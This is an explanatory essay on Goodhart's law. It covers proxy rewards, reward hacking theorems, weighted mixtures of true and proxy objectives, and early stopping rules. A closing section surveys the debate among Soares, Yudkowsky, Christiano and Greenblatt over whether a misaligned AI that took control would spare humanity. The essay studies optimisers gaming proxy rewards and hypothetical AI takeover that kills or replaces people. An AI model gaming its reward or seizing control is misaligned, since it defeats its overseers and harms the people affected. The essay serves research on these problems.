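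Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large the differences are. Suppose P gives one point per room, while the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most. Any two rooms are together worth more than the kitchen alone, so P never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, P wrongly ranks the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

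These safe cases depend on the robot not choosing at random whether to clean a room. If it can choose at random, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom becomes hackable too. Switching from always cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning just the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, raises P from 0 to 0.5 but lowers V from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include every policy that chooses actions at random, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank the policies in the same order, or at least one reward must be constant across policies. The proof is simplest for agents that can remember a coin toss. If V and P are unhackable and neither is constant, one policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. We can then rescale each measure so that the worst policy scores 0% and the best scores 100%.

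Now suppose some policy scores 60% on V and 40% on P. Compare it with tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst, which averages 50% on both measures. The original policy does better than the coin toss on V but worse on P, so the pair is hackable. This can be avoided only if each policy's percentage on V equals its percentage on P, in which case V and P rank all policies identically.

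Agents that choose each action from the current state alone can't use this coin toss. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" at every step would make them wander. The theorem still holds for them because, by the geometric argument given earlier, some small change in the policy raises P and lowers V unless V and P point the same way. This is true even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

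Useful unhackable proxies exist for most finite sets of policies, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite task. We can find one by gradually changing V towards a reward that reverses the order of two policies. Before any pair reverses, it must tie. At the first such tie, the reward ranks two policies equally that V ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse V's order for any pair.

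*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result. If the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line, no such proxy exists. The simplest case is a set of two policies. If V is higher for one of them, P can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or give both the same value.

### A bad move that exists and a bad move that training makes

Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, and that learned rewards almost certainly are too. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the standard for unhackability too restrictive because nearly every useful proxy fails it, so it doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

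Knowing that a proxy is hackable also isn't much help in predicting what training will do. A proxy is hackable if any option in the set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective, however small the loss and however unlikely the optimiser is to encounter that pair. In Neth's example, V and P are hackable because (4.25, 0) has a higher P than (3, 3) and a lower V. This is true wherever the optimiser starts, yet one that starts at (2, 2) ends with more V than it had.

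The definition is also symmetric between V and P, so a policy with low P and very high V is enough to make them hackable, even though an optimiser of P has no reason to find it. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but defend a strict definition because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and can suddenly find very different behaviour. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever path training took.

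Predicting harm requires knowing more than the two rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between P and V among all possible policies, the gap an optimiser encounters, and the largest fall in V along the optimiser's path. The last two depend on the search method and how long it runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a starting point, the base policy. A case counts only if P correlates with V under the base policy and the best policy for P earns less V than the base policy does. This definition comes much closer to testing whether following the proxy is worse than leaving things alone, but the result depends on the choice of base policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that falling short of a very good base policy may not be harmful, and that a single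 reference point can't distinguish a slight loss from a disaster.

They propose two reference points instead. The baseline value is the V that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the V of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft city turning into random blocks. A robot that breaks a vase leaves V just below the baseline, while one that undoes everything people have built brings it down to the orthogonal value. If doing nothing keeps V at 6, its value at (3, 3), and the orthogonal value is 0, then following P, which lowers V to 4.25, takes it about 29% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

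## How does the outcome change as the true objective gets more weight?

An optimiser that maximises P alone may do well or have catastrophic results. Suppose it instead maximises λV + (1 − λ)P, and λ rises in steps from 0 to 1. If it finds the exact best option at every step, V never falls, even if P conflicts with V. V can rise gradually, stay flat for a while or jump, depending on which combinations of V and P are available.

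### Why V never falls

Take two weights, λ₁ and a larger one, λ₂. Let a be the best option at λ₁ and b the best at λ₂. Because a is best at λ₁,

λ₁V(a) + (1 − λ₁)P(a) ≥ λ₁V(b) + (1 − λ₁)P(b)

and because b is best at λ₂,

λ₂V(b) + (1 − λ₂)P(b) ≥ λ₂V(a) + (1 − λ₂)P(a)

Adding the two and collecting terms gives

(λ₂ − λ₁) · [(V(b) − V(a)) − (P(b) − P(a))] ≥ 0

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, the change in V from a to b must be at least as large as the change in P. If V fell, P would fall at least as far, so a would beat b on both measures and score higher at every weight. That contradicts b being the best option at λ₂, so V can't fall. By the same reasoning, P can't rise.

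This is a standard argument. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Penalty Methods* add the same two inequalities together to show that a heavier penalty for breaking a constraint never leads to a larger violation. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves the result for two weighted objectives by ruling out the other cases one at a time.

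The earlier options A, B and C have V of 10, 0 and 7 and P of 0, 10 and 7. B is best when λ is below 0.3, C when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and A when it is above 0.7. So as λ rises, the best option's V rises from 0 to 7 to 10 and its P falls from 10 to 7 to 0. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that, in general, each option's score plotted against the weight is a straight line, and the best achievable score follows whichever line is highest. Here each line runs from the option's P at λ = 0 to its V at λ = 1, so its slope is V − P. A line that becomes the highest as λ rises must be steeper than the one it overtakes, which is the same result as the summed inequality.

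### What the proof assumes

The two inequalities hold only if the optimiser finds the exact optimum. If each search can fall short of the best score by up to ε, the same algebra lets V fall by as much as

ε · (2 − λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)

With ε = 0.1, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 could lower V by as much as 0.9, while raising it from 0 to 1 could lower V by at most 0.1. A small search error can therefore outweigh the effect of a small change in weight. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the exact optimum. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that training on several objectives generally converges to a point where no small step improves them all, which is necessary for an optimum but doesn't guarantee one. When training misses the mixture's optimum, separate experiments are needed to measure how raising λ affects V.

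The options must also stay the same. Suppose a more powerful search discovers a new option, E, with V = 3 and P = 20. Without E, the equal mixture (λ = 0.5) selects C, and V is 7. With E available, the optimiser selects E even at λ = 0.6, because E scores 9.8 and C scores 7. V is then only 3. So V can fall if someone raises λ and gives the optimiser more computing power at the same time.

The scale matters less, because the proof works in any units as long as they are the same at both weights. If P's values become ten times larger between two runs, a λ of 0.6 in the second run has the same effect as a λ of about 0.13 on the old scale. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's AI safety essay, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, lists this calibration problem among the unsolved difficulties of training on several objectives and calls setting a relative scale "unavoidable".

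P can itself be a sum of several proxies, but their proportions must not change. Suppose option a has V = 5 and scores 10 on the first proxy and 0 on the second, while option b has V = 0 and scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. With weights of 0.3 on V, 0.7 on the first proxy and 0 on the second, the optimiser picks a. With weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, it picks b, so V falls from 5 to 0 even though its weight went up.

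### Gradual and sudden rises

In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The true objective is V = x + y and the proxy is P = x, so the mixture is x + λy.

| λ | x | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

A small increase in y lowers x by 2^y/2^x times as much, and y has λ times the weight of x in the mixture. The optimiser therefore raises y until 2^y/2^x equals λ. When y is 0, the ratio is 1/19, so any λ below 1/19 (about 0.05) leaves y at 0 and V at 4.25. As λ increases past 1/19, V rises smoothly but more and more slowly. It hardly changes near λ = 1, because the optimiser is already close to the peak of V, where the curve is almost flat.

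If the limit is instead x + y ≤ 5, with neither feature below 0, and V = x + 2y and P = x, then the mixture is x + 2λy. Adding a unit of y always means giving up a unit of x, so the optimiser puts the whole limit into whichever feature has the larger coefficient. When λ is below 0.5, it chooses (5, 0) and V is 5. When λ is above 0.5, it chooses (0, 5) and V is 10. At exactly 0.5, every way of using up the limit ties, so V could be anything from 5 to 10. Halving the size of P's units, so that P = 2x, moves the jump to λ = 2/3.

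The two examples differ in the shape of the trade-off frontier, the set of options for which no available alternative has more of one measure without having less of the other. On a graph of P against V, all the points with the same mixture score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Maximising the mixture means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last available point. Raising λ tilts the line:

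- If the frontier curves outwards, the point of contact rolls along it and V rises gradually.
- If the frontier is straight, the point of contact jumps from one end to the other when the line lies flat against it.
- If the frontier has a sharp corner, the point of contact stays there over a range of weights and V doesn't change.

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) uses this link between weight and slope to explain why evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced results. In Neth's example, testing λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives eleven outcomes. Six have V between 6.47 and 6.64, and only one has V between 4.3 and 5.7. In the straight-line example, the same eleven weights would give no change, then a doubling, then no change again.

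### Compromises that no weight selects

A frontier can also bend inwards, as it does if option C drops to V = 4 and P = 4 while A stays at (10, 0) and B at (0, 10). C is still on the frontier, since neither A nor B beats it on both measures. But C scores 4 at every weight, while the scores of A and B always average 5, so at least one of them beats it and the optimiser never picks C. It picks B when λ is below 0.5 and A when λ is above 0.5, so V jumps from 0 to 10 as λ passes 0.5.

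The 2014 survey gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client, but there may be no pair of mineral prices that makes it the most valuable.

De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state the two standard theorems behind this. If every weight is positive, the best option for a weighted sum is always on the frontier. If the frontier is convex, meaning that it has no inward bends, every option on it is best for some set of weights. Chen and colleagues note that if the whole frontier bends inwards, a weighted sum finds only its endpoints.

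Inward bends occur in real problems. De Weer and colleagues used computers to design load-bearing structures, trading off measures such as the volume of material, flexibility under load and maximum stress. They found frontiers made of pieces from different families of locally optimal designs, with inward bends and sometimes gaps where one piece gave way to another, whereas engineers had often reported smooth, convex frontiers for such problems. Weighted sums could leave parts of these piecewise frontiers empty and crowd solutions into others.

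Someone who wants the compromise needs a different formula, such as Tchebycheff scalarisation. It measures how far an option falls short of the best achievable V and the best achievable P, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimises the larger result. With equal weights, A and B score 5 and C scores 3, so the formula selects C. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, found a smoothed version of this method the most robust on strongly non-convex frontiers. The formula needs the best achievable value of each objective, though, and in that study these values had to be estimated as training went on.

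Another method maximises P subject to a minimum for V. A minimum of 3 selects C, but De Weer and colleagues warn that no option qualifies if the minimum is too high. Smith and colleagues prefer to transform each measure so that losses count for more than equal gains. Even a simple transformation with diminishing returns changes the choice here. Adding the square roots of V and P gives C a score of 4, against about 3.2 for A and B.

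Letting the policy choose at random removes the inward bends. Picking A and B half the time each gives an average of 5 on both measures, which beats C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected returns of all such policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every policy on its frontier is therefore best for some set of weights.

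Several policies can tie for best at a given weight. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, one worth 0.2 on the first measure and 0.8 on the second, and the other worth the reverse. At equal weights, every way of randomising between them scores 0.5. At any other weights, one action is strictly better, so no weight singles out an even split. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that policies that never randomise can reach all the corners of the polytope. In a task with finitely many states and actions, V therefore rises with λ in steps, each a switch from one corner to another.

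### Mixing a true reward with a random one

The monotonicity proof applies only to an optimiser that has finished its search. Karwowski and colleagues varied the optimisation pressure as well as the weight. They drew two reward functions at random from the same distribution, treated one as V and the other as P, and blended them in ten steps. They optimised each blend at 27 levels of pressure and recorded the V of the resulting policies.

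The tasks came from four kinds of environment:

- Square grids, 2 to 14 cells wide, where the agent moves in four directions or waits, and an episode ends in one of two opposite corners.
- Cliff grids, 2 to 9 cells wide, where the agent must reach a corner and risks slipping off the edge, with probability 0.5, when it moves next to the cliff.
- Random environments with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, where chance determines how likely each action is to lead to each state.
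- Branching trees, 2 to 9 levels deep, where half the branches end the episode and half lead back to the root.

They also varied how heavily the agent discounted later rewards and what share of the rewards they set to zero. They controlled pressure in two ways. One gave the policy a bonus for acting randomly and gradually reduced that bonus. The other made the agent increasingly likely to pick the action with the highest long-run value. Both used value iteration, a planning algorithm that computes the policy almost exactly, so noise in learning had little effect.

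This produced 30,400 data points, each recording how V changed with pressure for one blend. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, or about 5,900. The size of the drop was the highest V reached minus V at full pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Drop sizes were roughly exponentially distributed, so small drops were much more common than large ones.

In further runs on random environments, V tended to peak earlier and drop further as the angle between the blend and V widened. But the angle accounted for only 12% of the variation in when the peak came and 8% in the size of the drop. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops, while the number of states made no detectable difference.

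The 19.3% figure shows that a Goodhart effect doesn't require an unusual or badly designed reward. It is less useful as a forecast, because it depends on the chosen environments and weights, and people don't pick their proxies at random. It also includes every drop, however small.

### Why the policy ends up at a different corner

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops using the geometry of occupancy measures, which list how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, and expected return is linear in them, so an optimiser first moves straight in the direction that raises its reward fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises V fastest, V rises too. When the optimiser reaches a boundary of the polytope, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lower V. It may reach further boundaries, turning each time,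 until it arrives at the corner where its reward is highest.

The triangle from the example with x + y ≤ 5 shows this in two dimensions. Start at (1, 1) and always move in the direction that raises x + 2λy fastest:

| λ | V at the start | V on reaching the edge | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 7.64 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

At λ = 0.25, the optimiser moves from (1, 1) to the edge at (3, 2). It can still raise the mixture by trading y for x, so it slides along the edge to (5, 0), and V drops from 7 to 5. At λ = 0.6, it slides the other way, to (0, 5). The direction depends on which side of the perpendicular to the edge the mixture points. V points about 18° to one side of the perpendicular, so a mixture tilted from V towards P by less than that leads to V's best corner, while one tilted further leads to P's. Two mixtures that differ only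 slightly can therefore lead to different corners.

Karwowski and colleagues' smallest example, with two states and two actions, has the same structure. One of its three rewards is the average of the other two, to within rounding, so the three correspond to λ = 1, 0.5 and 0. At λ = 0, V rises and then falls. They attribute this to the angle between the reward and V exceeding a critical value, beyond which the best policy is at a different corner.

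### More weight is not more pressure

In the triangle's table, V never falls down the last column, where λ rises for a finished optimiser, but it can fall along a row, where the pressure rises at a fixed λ. When λ goes from 0 to 0.25, the drop in V after its peak grows from 1 to 2, because the peak is higher and the final corner is the same. V is at least as high at every stage shown, so the larger drop doesn't mean that adding some of the true objective made things worse.

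Raising λ can even lower V if it unintentionally weakens the optimisation pressure. Suppose there are two options, with V = 1 and V = 0, and P is ten times V. The starting policy picks each half the time, and the KL penalty for moving away from it has strength 1. At λ = 0, the ideal policy picks the better option more than 99.99% of the time. At λ = 1, it does so only 73% of the time, because the reward is a tenth as large and the penalty hasn't changed.

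This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only the mixture and the optimiser is maximising the mixture minus a penalty. One way to restore the guarantee is to keep P and the penalty fixed while increasing the weight on V. The proof then applies with "P minus the penalty" as the proxy.

### Stopping early

If V may fall under high pressure, one response is to stop before it does. Karwowski and colleagues turn their earlier sin θ guarantee into a stopping rule. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between V and the training reward, the rule is to stop once the scaled reward's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ. The rate of gain can only decline along a path of steepest ascent, so they can prove that stopping there gives the best guaranteed V of any point on the path.

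In the triangle at λ = 0.25, the mixture is about 37° from V, so the threshold is 0.6. The rate is 1 until the optimiser reaches the edge and 0.32 along it, so the rule stops the optimiser at V = 7, before V would fall to 5. At λ = 0.6, the angle is about 13° and the threshold is 0.23, but the rate along the edge is only 0.09. The rule therefore stops the optimiser at V = 7.64, although continuing would have raised V to 10. The rule doesn't distinguish V from a reward at the same angle on the other side of the mixture, which would have fallen.

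In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented every drop in V, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff grids. In the random environments, half the runs lost almost nothing, and in some runs stopping early left V higher than full optimisation would have. Among the runs in which V would have dropped, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early helped only if the drop was more than about a fifth of V's full range. Since most drops were small, the rule suits tasks where avoiding any fall in V matters more than a high average.

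Early stopping also relies on a correct limit for the angle. If the limit is too wide, the optimiser only stops too soon, but if it is too narrow, the result can be as bad as never stopping. The exact calculation is infeasible in large environments because the number of non-random policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path even in their own tests.

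They also propose using the rule to decide when to learn more about V. The optimiser starts with a rough reward. Whenever it would have to stop under the rule, it requests a closer approximation to V and continues with that. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for V after finitely many requests, provided the limit on the angle shrinks towards zero as the requests continue. If each new reward is a mixture with more weight on V, this amounts to raising λ during training, but only when optimisation pressure has made the old weight unsafe.

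## Is a small weight on the true objective enough?

A small λ can describe two different agents. One doesn't know what people value, and gives V a 1% chance of being the right objective and P a 99% chance. The other knows that people value V, but mostly wants P and gives V only 1% of the weight. Expected utility weights each objective by its probability, so the first agent maximises 0.01V + 0.99P, as the second does, and both make the same choice when given the same options.

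The two agents respond differently to evidence. Suppose a unit of resources can produce one unit of V or one unit of P, so both agents spend everything on P. The unsure agent would spend up to 1% of its resources to find out which objective is right, because knowing would raise its expected score from 0.99 to 1. The other agent has nothing to find out. If the 1% probability is accurate, spending everything on P is the right decision 99 times in 100 for the unsure agent, whereas an agent that cares only slightly about what people really value makes the wrong decision every time.

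Either agent gives up P for V only when V is cheap. A change that gains some V and loses some P raises the sum if

P lost / V gained < λ / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.01 the limit is 1/99, so a change that loses one unit of P must gain at least 99 units of V. Moving from option B to option C in the earlier example loses 3 units of P and gains 7 of V. That is 3/7 of a unit of P lost per unit of V gained, more than 40 times the limit.

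### When doubt about the proxy makes no difference

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows P is imperfect but has no particular V in mind. It knows that V = P − X, but has only a probability distribution over the error X. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and each policy's expected V equals its P. The agent then maximises P as if P were certainly right, however large the errors might be.

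In Armstrong's example, V counts nails and P counts straight pieces of metal. As an agent that maximises P gains control of the world's metal production, P rises and the number of nails collapses. If errors were symmetric, Armstrong's reversed objective, 2P − V, would be just as likely as V. In this example, 2P − V is twice the number of straight pieces of metal minus the number of nails. Nobody wants that, so the symmetric distribution leaves out something people know.

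Armstrong turns this knowledge into a condition. Let π₀ be a default policy and π* the policy with the highest P. If π* yields less V than π₀, then

X(π*) − X(π₀) > P(π*) − P(π₀)

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher P than π*. So if an error satisfies the condition, its opposite fails it. Ruling out the errors that fail breaks the symmetry, and the agent now maximises P minus the average of the remaining errors. The condition is also stricter for more capable agents, because they can push P further above its default level.

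A commenter objected that the condition concerns only one policy. Suppose the default has V = P = 0, one alternative has P = 10, another has P = 9, and each alternative's error, P − V, is equally likely to be +20 or −20. The agent prefers the policy with P = 10. If it learns that this policy is worse than the default, the error must be +20 and V must be −10. But if the two errors are independent, the other policy still has an expected V of 9, so the agent switches to it. It will stay with the default only if it knows that the errors tend to occur together. Knowing that Goodhart effects happen therefore helps little without some idea of which policies share them.

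### Likeliest, easiest, or several at once

An agent with specific candidates for V may have good reason to ignore the less likely ones. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong describes a robot on a row of squares. One candidate rewards it for each turn on the left square, and the other for each turn on the right square. The robot thinks the first candidate is slightly more likely to be correct, so its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

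The one-sided policy looks unfair to the right-hand objective, but someone who cares about only one of the squares should prefer it if they don't yet know the probabilities or which square the robot will favour. If the robot picks a square and stays, there is an even chance that it is this person's square, which would give them reward on every turn. If the robot walks back and forth across three squares, it spends half its turns in the middle and only a quarter at each end.

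This reasoning assumes that V is as likely as any other candidate to prevail. Armstrong thinks it usually isn't, because people's values are complicated and a learning process biased towards simple explanations will favour crude proxies. V may even be missing from the list of candidates, in which case λ is 0 and treating the candidates more evenly won't help.

V may also be harder to achieve. Suppose a unit of resources produces a units of V or b units of P. With linear returns, the agent again puts everything into one objective, and it chooses V only if λa is greater than (1 − λ)b. At λ = 0.01, V would have to be more than 99 times as easy to produce as P. An agent that considers many candidate objectives will probably find a few that are extremely easy, and it will put its effort into those unless they are also very unlikely. Armstrong recommends first putting all the candidates on a common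 scale, but admits that every standard way of doing so introduces small distortions.

Diminishing returns have a larger effect. If each further turn on a square earns even slightly less than the one before, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong suspects that this explains much of the fear of Goodhart's law. People know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both, but they analyse the problem with linear objectives, which treat the two worlds as equal.

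### What a small weight buys

A budget with logarithmic returns shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an agent spends a fraction f_j of its budget on each objective j and maximises

Σ c_j · log f_j

where c_j is the weight on objective j. At the best split, moving a little money from one objective to another can't help, so the marginal value c_j / f_j must be the same for all of them. Each fraction is therefore proportional to its weight. The fractions add up to 1, which gives f_j = c_j / C, where C is the sum of the weights.

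With weights of 0.99 on P and 0.01 on V, the agent spends exactly 1% of its budget on V. Other shapes give very different answers:

| Returns on both objectives | V's share at λ = 0.01 | V's share at λ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | 0.01% | About one part in 10¹⁸ |
| Logarithmic | 1% | One part in a billion |

The returns on V matter most. If V's returns are logarithmic and P's are linear, V still gets about 1%, because the first small amount of spending on V is worth so much. If the two are swapped, V gets nothing.

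In the logarithmic case, V is the logarithm of its share of the budget. Each tenfold cut in the weight λ lowers V by about 2.3, so cutting it from 1 to one billionth lowers V by about 20.7. Cutting it from there to zero lowers V without limit, so by this measure a tiny weight is far closer to full weight than to zero.

The same model gives the cost of using the wrong weights. If the true weights are c_j and the agent uses ĉ_j, which sum to Ĉ, it loses

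C · Σ (c_j / C) · log[(c_j / C) / (ĉ_j / Ĉ)]

This is C times the KL divergence between the right split of the budget and the agent's split. Suppose V depends on two goods, each with a true weight of 0.5, but the agent gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The loss is 1.61, which is as bad as throwing away four-fifths of the budget and dividing the rest correctly. If the agent leaves out one good, the loss is infinite.

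Moderately wrong weights don't always produce a Goodhart effect, though. In simulations of this model, the agent misjudged each weight by a random factor and then ranked 1,000 random budgets by their estimated value. When the logarithm of that factor had a standard deviation of 1, so that estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.7, higher-ranked budgets were better on average all the way to the top. With a standard deviation of 3, or a factor of about 20, true value rose with rank across the bottom 950 budgets and then dropped sharply in the top 50, so the agent would have done better to pick a budget at the 95th percentile than the one it ranked highest. The effect was stronger with fewer goods and more similar true weights.

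### Would an AI that cared slightly about humans spare them?

The same arithmetic appears in a long debate about what would happen if a superintelligent AI took control of the world and mostly wanted something unrelated to people. One side assumes λ = 0. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave Earth alone, even though the rest of the universe holds far more energy. It can harvest both, so all that matters is whether Earth's living things contain more energy than it takes to extract it. He adds that the AI would have a reason to get rid of people because they might build a second superintelligence.

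In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and nobody should expect $77 from Arnault merely because he can afford it. Commenters replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. But the essay claims only that rich agents don't spend even small sums on goals they have no interest in. Sparing Earth would be easy for such an AI, but Yudkowsky argues that whether it does so depends almost entirely on whether it wants to.

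Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that people should therefore discuss what an AI would want. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, so even a tiny preference for killing or sparing people would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover closer to 50% than 99%.

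Suppose human survival is worth one unit of V, and everything the AI could ever do with its resources is worth one unit of P. If survival takes a billionth of those resources, any λ above about one in a billion is enough for the mixture to favour it. The dispute is over whether survival would take so little, whether the AI's concern would work like a weight in this formula, and whether it would be concern for V at all.

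### How cheap is sparing people?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates what an AI would lose by keeping humans alive. Most of the loss would come from delay. An AI expanding its industry at full speed might boil the oceans, so it would have to slow down or move people into shelters first. Greenblatt expects this to take less than a month, and very probably less than a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Food and energy would add little to this. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

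These figures are for a patient AI with no rivals. If several AIs are fighting for control, they lose almost nothing as a group by waiting a few days, but one of them could lose a large part of everything. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A weaker AI might also kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. In both cases, sparing people would mean giving up a substantial share of P, and a λ of one in a billion is far too small to make that worthwhile for the AI.

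Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would count a month's delay as a serious loss, and that an AI might never get round to such a minor priority. People and organisations are bad at acting on goals they care about only very slightly. Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI would have some small motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is roughly 70%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction.

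These are guesses. In the comments on the post, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%.

### A slight preference or a fixed share?

One commenter on Greenblatt's post called it a fallacy to infer that an agent that cares slightly about something will devote a small share of its resources to it. Suppose saving Earth means giving up one galaxy. The agent would lose a hundred billion stars, even though that galaxy may be only one of a billion within reach. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 would eat only peaches rather than devote 1% of the pantry to apples.

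This is the linear row of the table, with weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. The commenter concluded that small motives achieve nothing by default, and that Greenblatt must be assuming diminishing returns on the AI's other desires. In the budget model, that assumption isn't strictly necessary, since V can get its 1% even when P is linear. But then satisfying its concern for people has to matter more to the AI than anything else it could do with the galaxy. If P grows in proportion to resources, an AI that can reach ten times as many galaxies loses ten times as much P from the same month of delay.

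Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to expect at least one linear motive. Training might produce a jumble of a hundred different desires, but probably at least one of them could always be satisfied further with a little more energy. That desire would give the AI a use for every bit of sunlight, and any concern for people would have to outweigh it.

Greenblatt denied assuming diminishing returns. By caring slightly, Greenblatt meant being willing to spend something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. People often behave this way, and Greenblatt suggested that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes people and committees, but thought it a poor description of a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning.

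Under Greenblatt's definition, slight concern is enough almost by construction, so the disagreement is about how likely an AI is to have it. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on sparing people. That is much lower than the original 85%, which also counted other reasons for sparing people, chiefly trade. Aliens who care about humanity might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive, or the AI might keep them alive because it predicts that distant agents will reward such behaviour. Greenblatt considers trade the more likely reason, at about 75% if the AI takes such deals seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. But an AI that spares people only for trade puts no weight on V. It treats human survival as a way of getting more P, and it would stop protecting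 people as soon as the rewards stopped.

### Concern for the wrong thing

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but doubts that this would save anyone. People who preserve nature might also redesign it to their taste, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for humans might replace them with an improved version, which Soares counts as killing them. Soares cites the fragility of value, the idea that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leaves a world with almost nothing people would care about.

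In that case the AI maximises λH + (1 − λ)P, where H is only a proxy for V. If H takes few resources to satisfy, the AI can satisfy it completely, and the Goodhart problem reappears within the small share of resources meant to protect people. The commenter with the peaches made the related point that if tiny motives can decide Earth's fate, so can a tiny wish to make Earth more beautiful, more law-abiding or full of some other kind of intelligent life.

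The concern Greenblatt has in mind is respect for what existing intelligent beings actually want. An AI with that motive wouldn't "improve" people against their will. Critics called this a very narrow target for training to hit by accident. Greenblatt replied that humans put some weight on it despite its narrowness, and the critics replied that humans are a single example.

One of them also asked why, if training tends to produce the right kind of concern in small amounts, developers couldn't just amplify it. This seems the hardest question for the optimistic side. Lowering λ from 1 to one in a billion makes V less important to the AI, but it doesn't make V easier to specify. Soares therefore holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". The optimists' best answer is that people don't need to specify anything if an AI asks them what they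 want and listens, but whether training produces such a motive is an empirical question.

### Survival or most of the value?

A small weight on the true objective V might secure only a small fraction of the attainable value, even if V is exactly right. If V is proportional to the resources devoted to what people value, a billionth of the resources gives a billionth of the attainable V, which is hardly distinguishable from extinction. But the same billionth gives nearly all of the attainable V if V depends mainly on whether the people now alive survive and live well.

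This difference is much of the reason the argument is heated. Soares is mostly concerned with the future of the whole universe, so he has given little thought to whether humanity might keep a spare asteroid or a place in an alien zoo. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply, objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. He thought it would be misleading to warn them of near-certain death when one actually expects humanity to lose the universe, much like claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

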